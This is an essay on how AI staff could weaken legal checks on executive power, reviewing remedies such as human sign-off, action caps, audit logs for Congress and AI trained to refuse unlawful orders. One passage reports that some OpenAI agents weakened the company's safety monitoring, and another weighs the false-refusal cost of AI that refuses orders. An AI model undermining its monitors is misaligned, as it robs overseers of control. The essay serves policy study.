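In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) give the most direct account of the limits on executive power that AI staff might remove. They expect AI to strengthen the executive against Congress and the courts unless new policies prevent it. One reason is that a government can control data centres and model files more easily than the skills of millions of people. Another is that a president can act alone, while Congress needs hundreds of members to agree.

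Human subordinates have several reasons to refuse an unlawful order. The law protects them if they refuse, a later president might prosecute them if they obey, and they have consciences. AI staff would have none of these reasons by default, and developers would probably train them to obey.

The public learned of the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up. Developers would design government AI to keep secrets, so it would not leak, and officials might then give it their most controversial work.

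Speed creates a separate problem for the courts. A judge can often stop an unlawful policy while officials are still carrying it out. If software finishes carrying it out before anyone can sue, the victims can only ask for compensation, which is hard to win from the federal government and may not repair the damage. Some victims might not know whom to sue. If a program broke into an opposition politician's email, for example, it could be hard to prove that the program belonged to the government.

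The article is a research agenda and does not test these claims. O'Keefe and colleagues write that AI agents may be "perfectly obedient", but current agents are not. OpenAI, for example, found that some of its own agents had weakened its safety monitoring. Such disobedience offers little protection against unlawful orders, because an agent that ignores instructions at random is not judging whether they are lawful. The three also disagree about how far AI should enter government, and they recognise that presidents and the public could gain a lot from its use there.

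Most possible remedies are presented as questions for research. Each would restore a different limit, and some would also restore the harm.

### Human sign-off

Requiring a person to approve important decisions would restore the chance of refusal. Some rules already do this. Since 2018, European Union data protection law has generally given people a right not to face important decisions made by software alone, although member states can legislate exceptions. In the United States, the budget office's April 2025 memorandum requires human oversight of high-impact AI tools but lets agencies waive the requirement.

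Congress has considered a broader rule in the bipartisan Ensuring Accountability in Agency Rulemaking Act, which would stop junior officials from issuing regulations on their own signature. *Pulling back the curtain on DC's rulemakers?*, an opinion article in The Hill, supports the bill. It claims that 98 per cent of the Food and Drug Administration's final rules in the period it covers were invalid because no principal officer had approved them. Trump ordered a similar change days before leaving office in 2021, and Joe Biden repealed it. The bill is meant to strengthen political control, so it would help little against an abuse that the political leadership wanted.

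A signature can also become a formality. An official who must approve 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. Even with enough time, an official who expects to be fired for refusing will often sign. Schedule Policy/Career therefore weakens human approval as a safeguard, at least for the 50,000 people it covers. Approval would be a stronger safeguard if the law limited the number of cases per person and protected the signer's job, but presidents might challenge the job protection in court.

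### Caps and waiting periods

A cap on automated actions would directly restore a limit on how much an agency can do. Suppose an agency's software begins opening cases of an unlawful kind, and a judge needs 14 days to stop it. At 50,000 cases a day, the agency would open 700,000 before the judge's order. A cap of 500 a day would reduce that to 7,000.

But a cap would slow benefit payments as much as the punishment of enemies, unless Congress wrote different limits for each. A vindictive leader could also fill the daily quota with the people he most wanted to hurt, as in the second row of the earlier table. American federal law has no general cap of this kind.

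A waiting period seems better, because it gives courts time without limiting how much useful work the government can do. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, most major regulations cannot take effect for 60 days, which gives Congress time to vote against them. Congress could require a shorter delay before software froze a bank account or cancelled a visa. Officials would ask for emergency exceptions, and some would be justified. For example, a suspect who learns of a coming freeze can move the money. But each exception would also give a president a way round the delay.

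Congress could make it harder for commissions to approve actions. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to approve an action. No more than three of the Federal Trade Commission's five members may belong to one party, so a rule requiring four votes would give the other party a veto. The rule would have to require four votes even when seats are empty, because a president can now dismiss the other party's members. The drawback is that the commission might act slowly or not at all, and a president who wanted less regulation would have little reason to object.

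### Records open to Congress

Since AI staff would not leak, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether developers could design them to report abuses to Congress. Government systems might also send committees regular updates, or hand over records automatically when Congress issues a subpoena. American law so far requires much less. A 2022 statute required agencies to publish lists of their AI uses, but not a record of each decision.

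A complete log would be better evidence than most leaks, because it would show what instruction someone gave and when. But it would be far too long to read, so congressional staff would need software to search it, and officials who knew how the software worked could word their instructions to avoid detection. Presidents would cite the private information about citizens and the military secrets in the log as reasons to withhold it. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the possibility of an AI auditor that could check government systems without revealing sensitive material, though someone would have to check that auditor too.

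A bigger difficulty is that Congress may lack the political will to act. A human whistleblower can then go to a newspaper, but a log open only to committee chairs would do little when the president's party controls the committees. The minority party would need access too.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Developers could train AI staff to refuse unlawful orders, which would restore the check that appears most valuable in the invented table. This is difficult partly because such orders are probably rare. Suppose one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and AI staff correctly judge 99 per cent of lawful orders and 99 per cent of unlawful ones. Out of a million orders, they would refuse 99 of the 100 unlawful ones but also 9,999 lawful ones, so only about 1 per cent of their refusals would be correct.

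Reviewing 10,098 refusals at ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one lawyer. Hard cases would take longer, but a small office could still handle them. Who employed the lawyers would matter much more. If they worked for the president, they could approve every order he cared about. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that biased opinions from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which tells the executive branch what the law allows, could enable harmful uses.

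The democratic objection is that a company's software would overrule an elected president on contested questions of law. Judges disagree about such questions, and six of nine had just changed their answer to one in the removal case. A reasonable compromise would have the software refuse only clear violations, such as defying a court order, and refer less clear cases to a person. O'Keefe and colleagues ask how far Congress can impose conditions like these through its control over what the government buys. A president who disliked the conditions could veto a bill that imposed them.

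### Equal tools for Congress and the courts

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory suggests strengthening the institutions that watch the executive instead of slowing the executive down. In *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism*, Bolton and Thrower (2016) offer some evidence that this works. They argue that Congress restrains a president it opposes only if it has the staff and information to do so. Before the mid-1940s, Congress had few professional staff and relied on the executive branch for information. It then enlarged its committee staffs, improved its procedures for overseeing agencies and built up its own research service.

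Bolton and Thrower (2015), in *How spending more money on Congress helps check the President's executive power*, compared the number of executive orders issued under divided government, when the president faced an opposed Congress, with the number issued when one party controlled both branches. Their data ran from 1905 to 2013. Before 1945, presidents issued 55 per cent more orders a year under divided government. Afterwards, they issued 10 per cent fewer. The more Congress spent on itself, the fewer orders presidents issued under divided government.

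The earlier figure rests on few cases, since government was divided for only about six of those forty years. The divided years included the aftermath of the First World War and the depths of the Depression, when presidents had other reasons to issue orders. Presidents also tend to switch from executive orders to memoranda when the other party controls Congress. *Divided Government Strategic Substitution and Presidential Unilateralism* argues that this switch may undermine the restraint that Congress seems to impose.

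More staff cannot make a divided legislature act. Barber, Bolton and Thrower (2019), in *Legislative Constraints on Executive Unilateralism in Separation of Powers Systems*, argue that executives can act alone more freely when parties are polarised and majorities are thin, because the legislature is less able to retaliate. AI could help Congress find an abuse and draft a bill against it within a day, but the bill would still need votes, and usually the president's signature, to become law.

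To get such votes, Bhagwat and Brownstein propose that Congress create its own expert agencies, with members from both parties, to write bills on technical subjects such as cryptocurrency. If a large majority of an agency's members agreed on a bill, both houses would have to vote on it, and senators could not filibuster it. The plan would give Congress more expertise and a better chance of using it. But party leaders would have to give up control of the timetable, and either house could change its rules back.

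AI could help courts by letting judges read evidence and hear urgent cases faster, which would restore some of the time that automated government takes away. But faster courts would not necessarily be more accountable. Bernstein (2025), in separate work on judges, argues that written opinions, precedent and appeals encourage good aspirations but create little capacity for accountability. Judges also have to wait for someone to sue, and people are unlikely to sue if they do not know that software made a decision, or that the government made it at all.
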